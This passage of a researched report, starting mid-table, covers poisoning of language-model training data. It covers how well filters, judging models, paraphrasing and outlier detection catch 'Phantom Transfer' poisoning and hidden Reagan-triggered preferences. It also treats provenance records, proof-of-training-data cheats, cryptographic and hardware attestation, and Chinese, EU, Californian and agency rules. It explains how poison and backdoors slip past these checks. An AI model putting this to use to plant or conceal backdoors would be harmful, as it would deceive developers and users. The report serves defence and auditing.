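| Unusual-word filter | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
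| Unusual-word filter, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judging model | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judging model, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four outlier-detection methods (lowest to highest rate) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The four outlier-detection methods (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest) look for unusual groups or individual outliers among numerical summaries of the texts. Random removal was only a baseline, so the team tested ten actual defences. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack, but it was trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real developer would not have.

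Paraphrasing cut three of the four rates in this table by more than half. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, which seems too harsh for paraphrasing. It had less effect on the full GPT-4.1, where the rate for Catholicism fell from 64% to 44% and the rate for Reagan from 80% to 60%. Each rate comes from only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

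The filters caught every example of an older backdoor with an odd trigger word, but flagged less than 6% of the Phantom Transfer data, about as much as they flagged in clean data. The team did not test whether human reviewers would do better. It trained the open-weight students with LoRA, so the results don't show whether the preference would persist under full fine-tuning.

### Why the share of poisoned data matters here

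The datasets in the table were entirely poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The pretraining backdoors tested by Souly and colleagues instead needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents.

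A reader commenting on the team's blog post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), offers a plausible explanation. Clean examples can counteract a general fondness for Catholicism because it affects many answers, but a backdoor affects only prompts that contain its rare trigger, and clean data contains no examples that contradict it.

The effect also depended on the kind of prompt. Poisoned answers to 5,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, led the student to name the target more than half the time. With 5,000 moderately open prompts, the rate stayed below 20%. According to the blog post, mixing the poisoned open-ended answers with an equal amount of clean data removed the effect, but mixing them with poisoned answers to narrow factual questions did not.

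A developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much of a fine-tuning set comes from any one generator or vendor. A few dishonest annotators could not supply a large share of the set, but a company that sells a complete dataset could. The limit has to apply to the generating model as well as the seller, because several vendors might use the same model.

Dilution may be less helpful against a hidden trigger. In another experiment, Gemma rewrote 25,000 prompts under an instruction to love Reagan, then answered them under a separate instruction to love Catholicism. Student models trained on this data mixed with 25,000 clean examples favoured Catholicism much more when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this.

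### Trusting the generator and its operator

In Phantom Transfer, the clean and poisoned datasets came from the same models and prompts but differed in the system prompt and the filters. An accurate record of both would have exposed an attack that the informed judge missed, which is a strong reason to record how a model generated its data. But a dishonest vendor would leave the poisoning instruction out of the record, and a signature would show only who made the false statement.

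If the developer has the same model, it can test the record by rerunning some of the prompts with the recorded settings and comparing the answers. A hidden instruction would probably make many of the answers differ, though small differences between computers can also change a model's output. The test is impossible if the model ran on an online service that has since replaced it. Buying only the prompts and generating the answers itself is safer for the developer.

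If someone had fine-tuned the generator to express love for the UK, it would produce poisoned data without a special system prompt, and a repeated run would reproduce the poison. The developer therefore has to check which models the generator was derived from and obtain it from a trustworthy source, as it would any other part of the training data.

Draganov and colleagues want developers to check provenance and put more effort into auditing the trained model, including its internal workings. In their own audits, they asked models directly about their preferences. A judging model found something wrong in every test of the simpler attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on models with a hidden trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

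Hughes, Xing and colleagues had similar difficulty with simpler backdoors in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time and assumed the auditor already knew what the backdoor was meant to do. A generation record can help supply that knowledge. For example, if the recorded system prompt praises a politician, the auditor knows to test the model's opinions of that politician.

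## How can a buyer or auditor check another organisation's data records?

A generation record can guide an audit only if its owner shares it and has filled it in honestly. Suppose a seed company wants to buy a gardening assistant that GardenLab fine-tuned on its 50,000 vegetable questions and answers. GardenLab may keep excellent logs and hashes on its own computers, but the seed company will normally get only a short document listing what went into the product. A signature lets the seed company check that nobody has altered the document, but somebody has to compare the document with the model or the training run to find out whether it is true.

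### What a bill of materials contains

The document is usually a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a buyer who hears of a flawed component can search the inventory for that component. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partners, updated the general list of fields for software inventories in July. The list now includes a hash for each component and a signature by the inventory's author. It also applies to AI software, but leaves out fields that only AI systems need.

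The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had supplied those in May 2026, in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries agreed on groups of fields for the system, its models, its datasets and so on. Ten of the fields describe each dataset:

| Field | What GardenLab might enter |
|---|---|
| Name | tomato-questions |
| Description | Private dataset for fine-tuning |
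| Content | Questions and answers about vegetables, stored as JSON text |
| Identifier | Web address of the exact version |
| Hash | Hash of the dataset file |
| Provenance | Who made it, which model wrote the answers and how, and how staff filtered and labelled them |
| Statistical properties | Average length of an answer |
| Sensitivity | No personal data; some text under copyright |
| Dependency relationship | Filtering and labelling software; any dataset it derives from |
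| Licence | Link to the terms |

Most of the security information belongs under provenance. The G7 group suggests recording the contributing organisations, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, the generation method. The list doesn't include individual web domains, so a vendor could arguably fill in the field with "web crawl, 2024 to 2026". A buyer who wants to know whether a particular forum is in the data has to ask the vendor for more detail.

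The dataset fields also omit the version, the date and the hash method, all of which the G7 group wants for models. A 64-character hash could come from SHA-256 or the newer SHA3-256, and a buyer who guesses wrong will think somebody has altered the file. GardenLab should add all three fields.

The list is voluntary, and the G7 group accepts that an inventory does little for security unless the buyer connects it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. That works well for software because public databases list known flaws by component and version. No database of poisoned datasets is as well established, so the seed company might have an accurate inventory and nothing to check it against.

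### Datasets in CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list describes what to record but doesn't set a file format. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a software security community, and became an Ecma International standard in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*. A short CycloneDX file for GardenLab's dataset could look like this, with the hash cut short:

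```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "name": "tomato-questions",
    "version": "2026-05-01",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41..." }],
    "data": [{
      "type": "dataset",
      "description": "50,000 model-written answers for fine-tuning",
      "classification": "confidential",
      "governance": {
        "owners": [{ "organization": { "name": "GardenLab" } }]
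      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The format name and version at the top follow the CycloneDX reference. The software documentation *Class ComponentData* explains the dataset fields, including the classification, which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm its theft or alteration would do. The governance field can name a dataset's owners, stewards and custodians, the people or organisations who manage, oversee and safeguard it (erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.DataGovernance*). The buyer can then contact them about problems. GardenLab would probably have to use the free-text description to explain how it collected the data.

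SPDX has separate fields for the collection process, the preparation steps, known biases and sensitive personal information. SPDX's *Dataset* also requires every dataset to have both a declared licence, which the publisher states, and a concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. If the two differ, somebody may have reposted the data under a false licence. SPDX gives a security reviewer more to read, but the collection field is free text, so a program can't easily compare different vendors' answers.

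The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, began its Data Provenance Standards in 2023 and published version 1.0 in 2024. The standards body OASIS has since taken up the work. The standards have fields for a dataset's source, provenance and permitted use. These record, for example, who issued the dataset, where and when the data originated, how it was generated and where to find proof of consent. The fields would help the seed company reject data that it has no right to use. As with the other formats, they are reliable only if the vendor fills them in truthfully.

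### Empty and meaningless entries

Public records are often incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP program to build bills of materials from the public Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of the resulting files had any dataset information. Nearly all had a description, but just 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

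The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and every file earned 20 points for basic fields such as the format's name and version. The 269 files with the top score, 68.7, included many converted copies of well-known models such as Llama. Someone who converts a model to run on a smaller computer usually hasn't seen its training data, so a high score doesn't show that the publisher knows where the data came from.

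These figures describe what publishers write on free public pages, and a paying customer can demand better records. The figures also depend on what one program can extract from those pages. Several fields, including information about training, were empty in every file, which may be partly because the program failed to extract the information.

### Linking the dataset to the model

A complete inventory can still list the wrong dataset. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) make the fair complaint that CycloneDX and SPDX don't cryptographically link a trained model to its data. They also point out that nobody verifies model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for many of their own models. They are wrong that SPDX lacks a specific structure for datasets, since version 3.0.1 has one.

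Their remedy is a separate signed record for each dataset, the training code, the settings and the finished weights (the model's learned numbers). The record for the weights refers to the others. If somebody changes one of GardenLab's answers after signing, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Safronov and colleagues present this as a way to detect poisoning, but it detects only poison added after GardenLab signs. They acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure" here, and they haven't yet worked out how a signer would withdraw approval after finding poison in a signed dataset.

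One proposal for very large datasets is to hash and sign only a sample of the data blocks. An edit to any other block would then go undetected, and the time saved hardly seems worth that risk. One machine hashing 500 megabytes a second would need 23 days for a petabyte, but 100 such machines could finish in under six hours.

A buyer or auditor still has to rely on GardenLab's claim that it trained the model on the dataset. GardenLab could train on one dataset and sign a record naming another.

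### Testing the claim against the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how an auditor could test such a claim. They call the approach proof-of-training-data, though their version is a set of statistical tests and not a mathematical proof. The trainer gives the auditor the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. The data used between two checkpoints is a segment. The method works as follows:

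1. Before training, the trainer calculates a random seed from the data:

   *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

   Here H is a cryptographic hash, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the data items, ∘ joins values end to end, and *r* is a random number. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different order, so the trainer can't later find a more respectable dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
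2. The auditor tests whether the model learned each segment when the trainer says it did. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the auditor calculates

   M(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on *d*),

   where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the loss on a tomato question and the average on held-out text are both 3.2 just before the question's segment, and 2.9 and 3.1 just after. M has then risen from 0 to 0.2 at the right moment. Testing 1% of the items is enough.
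3. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. The auditor retrains the suspicious segments, and perhaps a few random ones, and compares the results with the trainer's checkpoints. Hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues simulated four ways of cheating:

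| Cheat | What the trainer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins checkpoints from two runs to hide the early data of the second | A jump in the weights; no memory of segments before the join |
| Interpolation | Hides that jump by inserting averages of the two models | The invented checkpoints show no memory of their supposed data |
| Subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Too many declared items that the model doesn't remember |
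| Addition | Adds undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% of program code | A jump in the weights, then a mismatch on retraining |

Undeclared additions matter most for poisoning and are the hardest to detect. The memory test can't find them because the auditor doesn't have the hidden items. In these experiments, a segment held about 490 million tokens, so adding 5% meant about 25 million. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents totalling about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues didn't measure the smallest addition they could detect, but they say their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. A small direct edit to the weights would also escape detection.

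If the poison is in the declared data, every test will pass, because the model did train on that data. But the auditor has the data and can search it for the poison.

With a 1% sample, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and retraining one of the 18 segments adds another 5.6%. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers now train models, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. The trainer can't hash those attempts in advance because they don't exist yet.

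### Proofs that keep the data secret

GardenLab may not want to show an auditor its data and model. A zero-knowledge proof would let GardenLab prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. GardenLab first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the dataset without disclosing it, much as a hash does. It then proves that running the declared training procedure on the committed dataset produces the model it is selling.

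Such a proof is difficult to produce because it has to cover every calculation in the training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiment would take six months to prove, and GPT-2 is about 12 times larger than that image model.

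Fine-tuning is easier to prove than pretraining, especially with LoRA, which trains only small add-ons to a model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs of the whole LoRA process for models with billions of parameters, though it lists the time and hardware needed as things to improve. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also proves how the training program selected its batches, so a trainer can't slip in a batch from outside the committed dataset. GardenLab fine-tuned an existing model, so these methods are much closer to practical use for it than a proof of pretraining, but they don't cover the data used to train the original model.

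*ZKPROV* (2025) attaches a proof to each answer a model gives. The proof is meant to show the user that the answer came from a model trained on data approved by an authority. The authority still has to decide whether the data deserves approval.

Liang and colleagues reached 13 billion parameters by proving something easier, a finished model's score on a test. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the trainer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. The trainer then runs the model once and proves the score. Liang and colleagues added up measurements of the separate operations to estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds at this size. The auditor can check it in less than half a second. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half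 an hour, once per model.

This proves a test result but doesn't show which data produced the model. But if the model predicts the text of a particular propaganda article suspiciously well, the article may have been in the training data, though copies or quotations of it could have the same effect. The test won't find a backdoor unless the auditor happens to include the trigger.

### Training on hardware the owner can't tamper with

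Trusted hardware of the kind Atlas uses can also provide evidence for a buyer. It isolates a program and signs a statement identifying that program. The buyer doesn't need a proof of every calculation, but has to trust the chip's maker. For a long time this protection was available mainly on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips (GPUs) used for training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside such protection as often impractical on older equipment. It proposes running the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU and having the protected processor recheck some of them at random.

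Newer Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer can check signed statements from both the processor and the GPU, and the system encrypts traffic between the two chips.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used this equipment in *PAL\*M* to record what went into a training run. Their software hashes the data, settings, tokenizer and finished model, and the hardware signs the result. A large dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after the software has hashed it. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it for training.

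Training programs read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. To avoid this, Chantasantitam and colleagues turn each record *b* into a large number *h*(*b*) and multiply the numbers together:

MSH = ∏ *h*(*b*)^*m*(*b*),

where *m*(*b*) is the number of times the program reads the record. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, just as 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the result a fixed size. Each record also includes its position in the dataset, so swapping two records on the disk changes the result.

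Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Hashing the data this way added 24 minutes to a 401-minute training run, or about 6%, and roughly 2% or less to fine-tuning. It slowed data preparation much more, because hashing a record takes about as long as cleaning it. One preparation job went from 236 to 379 seconds, an increase of about 60%. They report this as 38% because they divide the extra time by the longer total.

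All these figures compare the system with a machine already running in protected mode, so they leave out the overhead of that mode. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this overhead is under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. It could be higher for training across many GPUs, because the chips constantly exchange results. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single GPU and left distributed training to later work, so their results don't show that a leading developer could attest a full pretraining run.

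They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that designers of these systems have accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed. This is a serious gap if GardenLab trains on its own machines, because the buyer needs to check GardenLab, which has physical access to them. Renting the machines from a large cloud company would reduce the risk.

### How much should a vendor reveal?

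Vendors have good reasons to keep their data sources secret. A dataset can be a company's most valuable asset, and a published source list shows attackers where to plant poisoned data. But if someone discovers next year that a gardening forum was malicious, a seed company that uses the vendor's assistant will need to know whether it was trained on that forum. The public summaries that some laws require are unlikely to be detailed enough for the company to find out.

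| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Who sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bill of materials | Any size | Small | Nobody outside the vendor |
| Proof-of-training-data | 124 million parameters for the cheating tests | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | The auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | Nobody outside the vendor |
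| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus the commitment | Nobody, and the proof isn't about the data |
| Protected hardware | 124 million for full training; 8 billion for fine-tuning | About 6% and 2%, plus the protected mode | Only the protected program |

For most purchases, sending an auditor to the vendor will be cheaper than using any of the cryptographic methods. The auditor can read the source list and logs under a confidentiality agreement, pick some items at random, and trace them from collection to the training files. The buyer learns the result without seeing the data. For more sensitive material, Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Outside the cluster, the auditor would receive only hashes.

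The buyer can also ask whether a particular domain is on the list. If GardenLab commits to an alphabetical list of its source domains, it can later prove that a domain is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries it would have appeared between. The seed company learns two names instead of the whole list. GardenLab could have used the forum but left it off the list, so the contract should make the list binding and let an auditor compare it with the logs.

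A hash of the dataset is useful to a buyer mainly if the vendor trained on a public corpus with a published hash, or if an auditor has examined the same files. Otherwise the buyer has nothing to compare it with. SPDX provides for auditors to request dataset records for this kind of review, including security checks.

### A certificate of "no known compromised data"

When a buyer asks for the certificate that the NSA and its partners recommend, a careful vendor will promise only that the dataset contains "no known compromised data". This covers only what the vendor knows, so a vendor that has never checked for poisoned data can sign it truthfully.

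Its value as evidence depends on how likely the vendor's checks were to find something. Suppose 1% of datasets like GardenLab's are poisoned, and GardenLab checked 4,000 items out of 10 million. As with the forum, that would catch 250 poisoned items about 9.5% of the time. If GardenLab found nothing and signed honestly, the chance that the dataset is poisoned becomes

(0.01 × 0.905) ÷ (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%.

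The certificate has lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%. If the check caught 90% of poisoned datasets, the same certificate would lower the risk to about 0.1%. The buyer should therefore ask which checks the vendor ran, on which files, and with what results.

The certificate is more useful as a contract term, because a vendor that signs it while hiding a known break-in has made a false statement. It has to state whose knowledge counts, because the sales department may not have heard about an incident that the security team is investigating. It should also cover subcontractors, identify the dataset by its hash, and carry a date. The certificate doesn't cover problems discovered after the vendor signs it, so the contract should require the vendor to report those within a fixed number of days.

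## What do governments and standards bodies require?

The agencies that recommend a certificate of "no known compromised data" can't require vendors to sign one. Most of what governments have published about poisoned training data is also only advice. The EU and California have binding laws on training data, but these mainly require developers to tell the public what data they used. China has officially voluntary national standards that support the process for registering companies' AI services with regulators.

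### China's two checks on every source

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) contains the closest thing to a government-imposed source list. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers AI services offered to the public, chiefly those that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory.

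However, Chinese rules from 2023 require such services to undergo a security assessment, and regulators need criteria for it. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that the standard's 2024 predecessor had no legal force but was very important because it was the only fairly detailed guide to that assessment. A company that ignored the new standard would probably have trouble launching its service.

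The standard counts a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset as one source. To use the gardening forum, a developer would have to:

1. Sample the forum's posts at random before collecting them, and leave the forum alone if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. Collect the posts and record when and where it got them.
3. Sample the collected posts, and keep them all out of training if more than 5% of the content is prohibited.
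4. Filter everything that remains, using methods such as keywords, classifiers or human spot checks.

The second sample could show that the site changed after the first sample, or that the crawler received different pages from the ones the reviewer saw, but only if the new pages contained prohibited material.

Appendix B of the standard gives reference methods for an audit, including minimum sample sizes:

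| What the auditor checks | Minimum sample | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| Source assessments before and after collection | 10% of each set of records | No use of sources over the 5% limit |
| Open datasets | 10% of the datasets | Compliance with the licence, or other authorisation |
| Data the developer collected | 1,000 items, with 100 of them checked again | A time and source for every item; among the 100, nothing that others had barred from collection |
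| Purchased data | 10% of transactions | A contract, the supplier's commitments and evidence, and the developer's review of them |
| User input | 10% of the data or 1,000 items | The user's authorisation |
| Content of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable by hand and 98% by software |

These samples are better for finding missing records than for finding poisoned posts. A developer fails that part of the audit if even one of the 1,000 items lacks a collection record. A developer without records for 1% of its collected data would almost certainly fail, while one without records for 0.01% would pass about nine times in ten.

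If a dataset is only a list of links, as LAION-400M is, the developer has to treat the files it downloads as data it collected itself. It therefore needs its own record of the downloads, which would help an investigator work out whether a domain had changed hands before the developer downloaded from it.

Under the rule on purchased data, a developer must not use the data if the supplier can't provide commitments about its source, quality and safety, with supporting evidence. This is stricter than the guidance from Western agencies, which recommends a certificate.

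### What the 5% limit measures

The limit applies to 29 kinds of prohibited content, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. It does not apply to poisoning. A newspaper archive could fail because 6% of its articles criticised the government, even if nobody had tampered with it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a related Chinese draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The titles of these standards use a Chinese word that can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" for GB/T 45654 because its drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems,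 not sabotage.

The list does include "false and harmful information", which might cover some planted lies but would not obviously cover a post containing a trigger followed by gibberish. Even if every poisoned post counted as prohibited, the limit would be far too loose to stop a backdoor. In a forum of 10 million posts, it would allow 500,000 poisoned posts, when 250 can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

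GB/T 45654 addresses backdoors at a later stage, by requiring developers to inspect their models regularly and deal with any backdoors they find, for example by further fine-tuning. This requirement is hard to meet because current audits recover hidden triggers poorly, and the standard's rules on sources do little to make it easier.

### The blacklist in the 2023 draft

China's standards committee originally proposed an explicit denylist. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) would have required each developer to keep a "corpus source blacklist", add any source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content, and never train on a listed source. The draft's rules on sources included no procedure for removing a source from the list.

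TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published in February, kept the 5% limit but replaced the blacklist with the checks before and after collection, which the national standard then adopted. A developer now has to judge a source on a current sample, so it can use a site again once the site has removed its prohibited content. A developer can still keep a denylist to save work, but the standard no longer requires one.

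The 2024 document also strengthened the rule for purchased data, which in the 2023 draft had only required sellers to provide material showing that the data was legal. Both documents banned training on information that Chinese law requires companies to block, and the 2024 version extended the ban to information blocked under policy documents. The source rules in the 2025 standard don't repeat this ban, although much of that material would fall under the 29 prohibited kinds.

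### Addresses required, poisoning checks optional

A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025), took effect on the same day and covers provenance in more detail. Developers who follow it must attach source details to each item of training data. These are the address for a web page, the dataset's name and the organisation that supplied it for a purchased or shared dataset, and the service and a user identifier for user data.

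A developer that fine-tunes on text from an AI service must record the provider, the version, the date it obtained the text and an identifier for the data. It does not have to record the system prompt, which contained the poisoning instruction in Phantom Transfer. The developer must also keep training batches separate and labelled so that investigators can trace their contents.

The standard mentions both poisoning that makes the whole model worse and poisoning aimed at particular inputs. But it only recommends checking for either kind, and the assessment treats the check as optional. A developer who records an address for every document can therefore pass without testing for poisoning.

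One rule could unintentionally exclude ordinary web crawls. Each type of data, such as images or text in one language, must have several sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of that data. If every website counted as a source, no type of data could come from more than 100 websites. The assessment section refers to each *kind* of source, so the drafters may have meant broad groups such as websites, suppliers and users.

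### The EU's public summary

In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must publish a summary of their training content. This is a duty under the AI Act, the main European law on AI, and it also applies to models released under open licences. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers have to fill in:

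| Type of data | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| The developer's own web crawl | Names of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
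| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services |
| Model-generated data | Names of generating models on the market; information about any others |

The form also covers the removal of illegal content. It gives "blacklists" as one example of a method, but developers don't have to publish the lists.

Small companies list the largest 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Other companies list the largest 10%, so a crawl of a million sites would produce a list of 100,000. A site set up to deliver 250 poisoned pages would probably be among the 900,000 left out. The list uses names such as "example.com", so thousands of blogs on Blogspot would appear as one entry.

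The domain list covers only pages that the developer crawled or had crawled for it. A developer that relies on Common Crawl can name the snapshot under public datasets and list no domains for it. Outsiders can look up what Common Crawl contains, but they can't tell which pages the developer kept after filtering.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that a developer uses. For a developer using 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. That developer could use all of MixtureVitae, which has 211 billion tokens, without naming it.

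The Commission intended the summaries mainly to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright and privacy. It also hopes researchers will use them to study the risks of training data, but it limited the detail to protect trade secrets. It recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain missing from the list. Such disclosure is voluntary, and a security team investigating a hostile site might not qualify as having a "legitimate interest".

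According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

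### The EU code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the copyright chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The EU is to publish a page of links to the official lists of such sites.

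This is a denylist, and public authorities decide what goes on it, so site owners have someone to appeal to. It applies to sites recognised at the time of the crawl, so a developer doesn't have to remove pages from a site that an authority lists a month later. The later list would be more useful for security, because investigators often identify a hostile site only after crawlers have visited it.

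The final code does not require signatories to check how third parties crawled protected content, according to lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to find this out, including whether the third parties' crawlers obeyed robots.txt. The lawyers also note that the drafters strengthened the rule on infringing sites, which had previously required only reasonable efforts. A signatory therefore has firm duties for its own crawler but fewer for a corpus that someone else crawled, whose history is usually harder to check.

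The code's safety and security chapter requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The check is one of four measures against insiders and similar threats, and another is background checks on staff. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so many developers who sign the code won't have to follow it.

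### What the EU has postponed

The AI Act's Article 15, which isn't yet in force, requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Article 10 requires the developers of these systems to manage how they collect data and where it comes from. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit decisions.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses just mentioned. The amendment did not postpone the public summary.

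AKOS also lists a duty, in force since 2 December 2026, for generative AI systems already on the market before August to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Corpus builders could use these marks to recognise some model-written pages, but an attacker can use a model that adds no marks.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that offer generative AI to people in California, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

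The law does not require a list of domains, a dataset version or a hash. A developer could name "publicly available web pages" as a source and give a buyer no way to find out about the gardening forum. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition to enforce it.

### Advice from the security agencies

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners focuses much more on attackers. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, especially defence contractors, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Besides the measures on sources, signatures and storage, it recommends checking that descriptions of data are complete and consistent before training, because an attacker can also do damage by altering those descriptions. The agencies accept that filtering a web-scale corpus is a "best-effort endeavor"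 and want suppliers to provide test results showing how well their filters work.

Some of the advice is outdated. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues and the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments have since shown that developers can't rely on this against backdoors. The agencies also suggest that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while gradual ones probably don't, but a backdoored model may show no change until someone uses the trigger.

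Australia's cybersecurity agency led a second guide, on AI supply chains, published in October 2025. Seven agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States joined the Australian agency for a revised edition in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which include a new section on quarantining and testing data.

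That section recommends storing outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, scanning it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and having staff move it to internal systems only after it passes. This is sensible protection against files that attack the computer opening them, but it is weaker against poisoned text, since the automated filters tested on Phantom Transfer barely detected it.

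The revised guide, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also recommends training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers. A model whose answers differ from the others' may have learned from poisoned data, though the agencies accept that the cost may be too high for less risky projects. The comparison could reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs included its trigger. Under the guide, organisations should also obtain a bill of materials for AI systems, a kind of inventory that the G7 group later specified.

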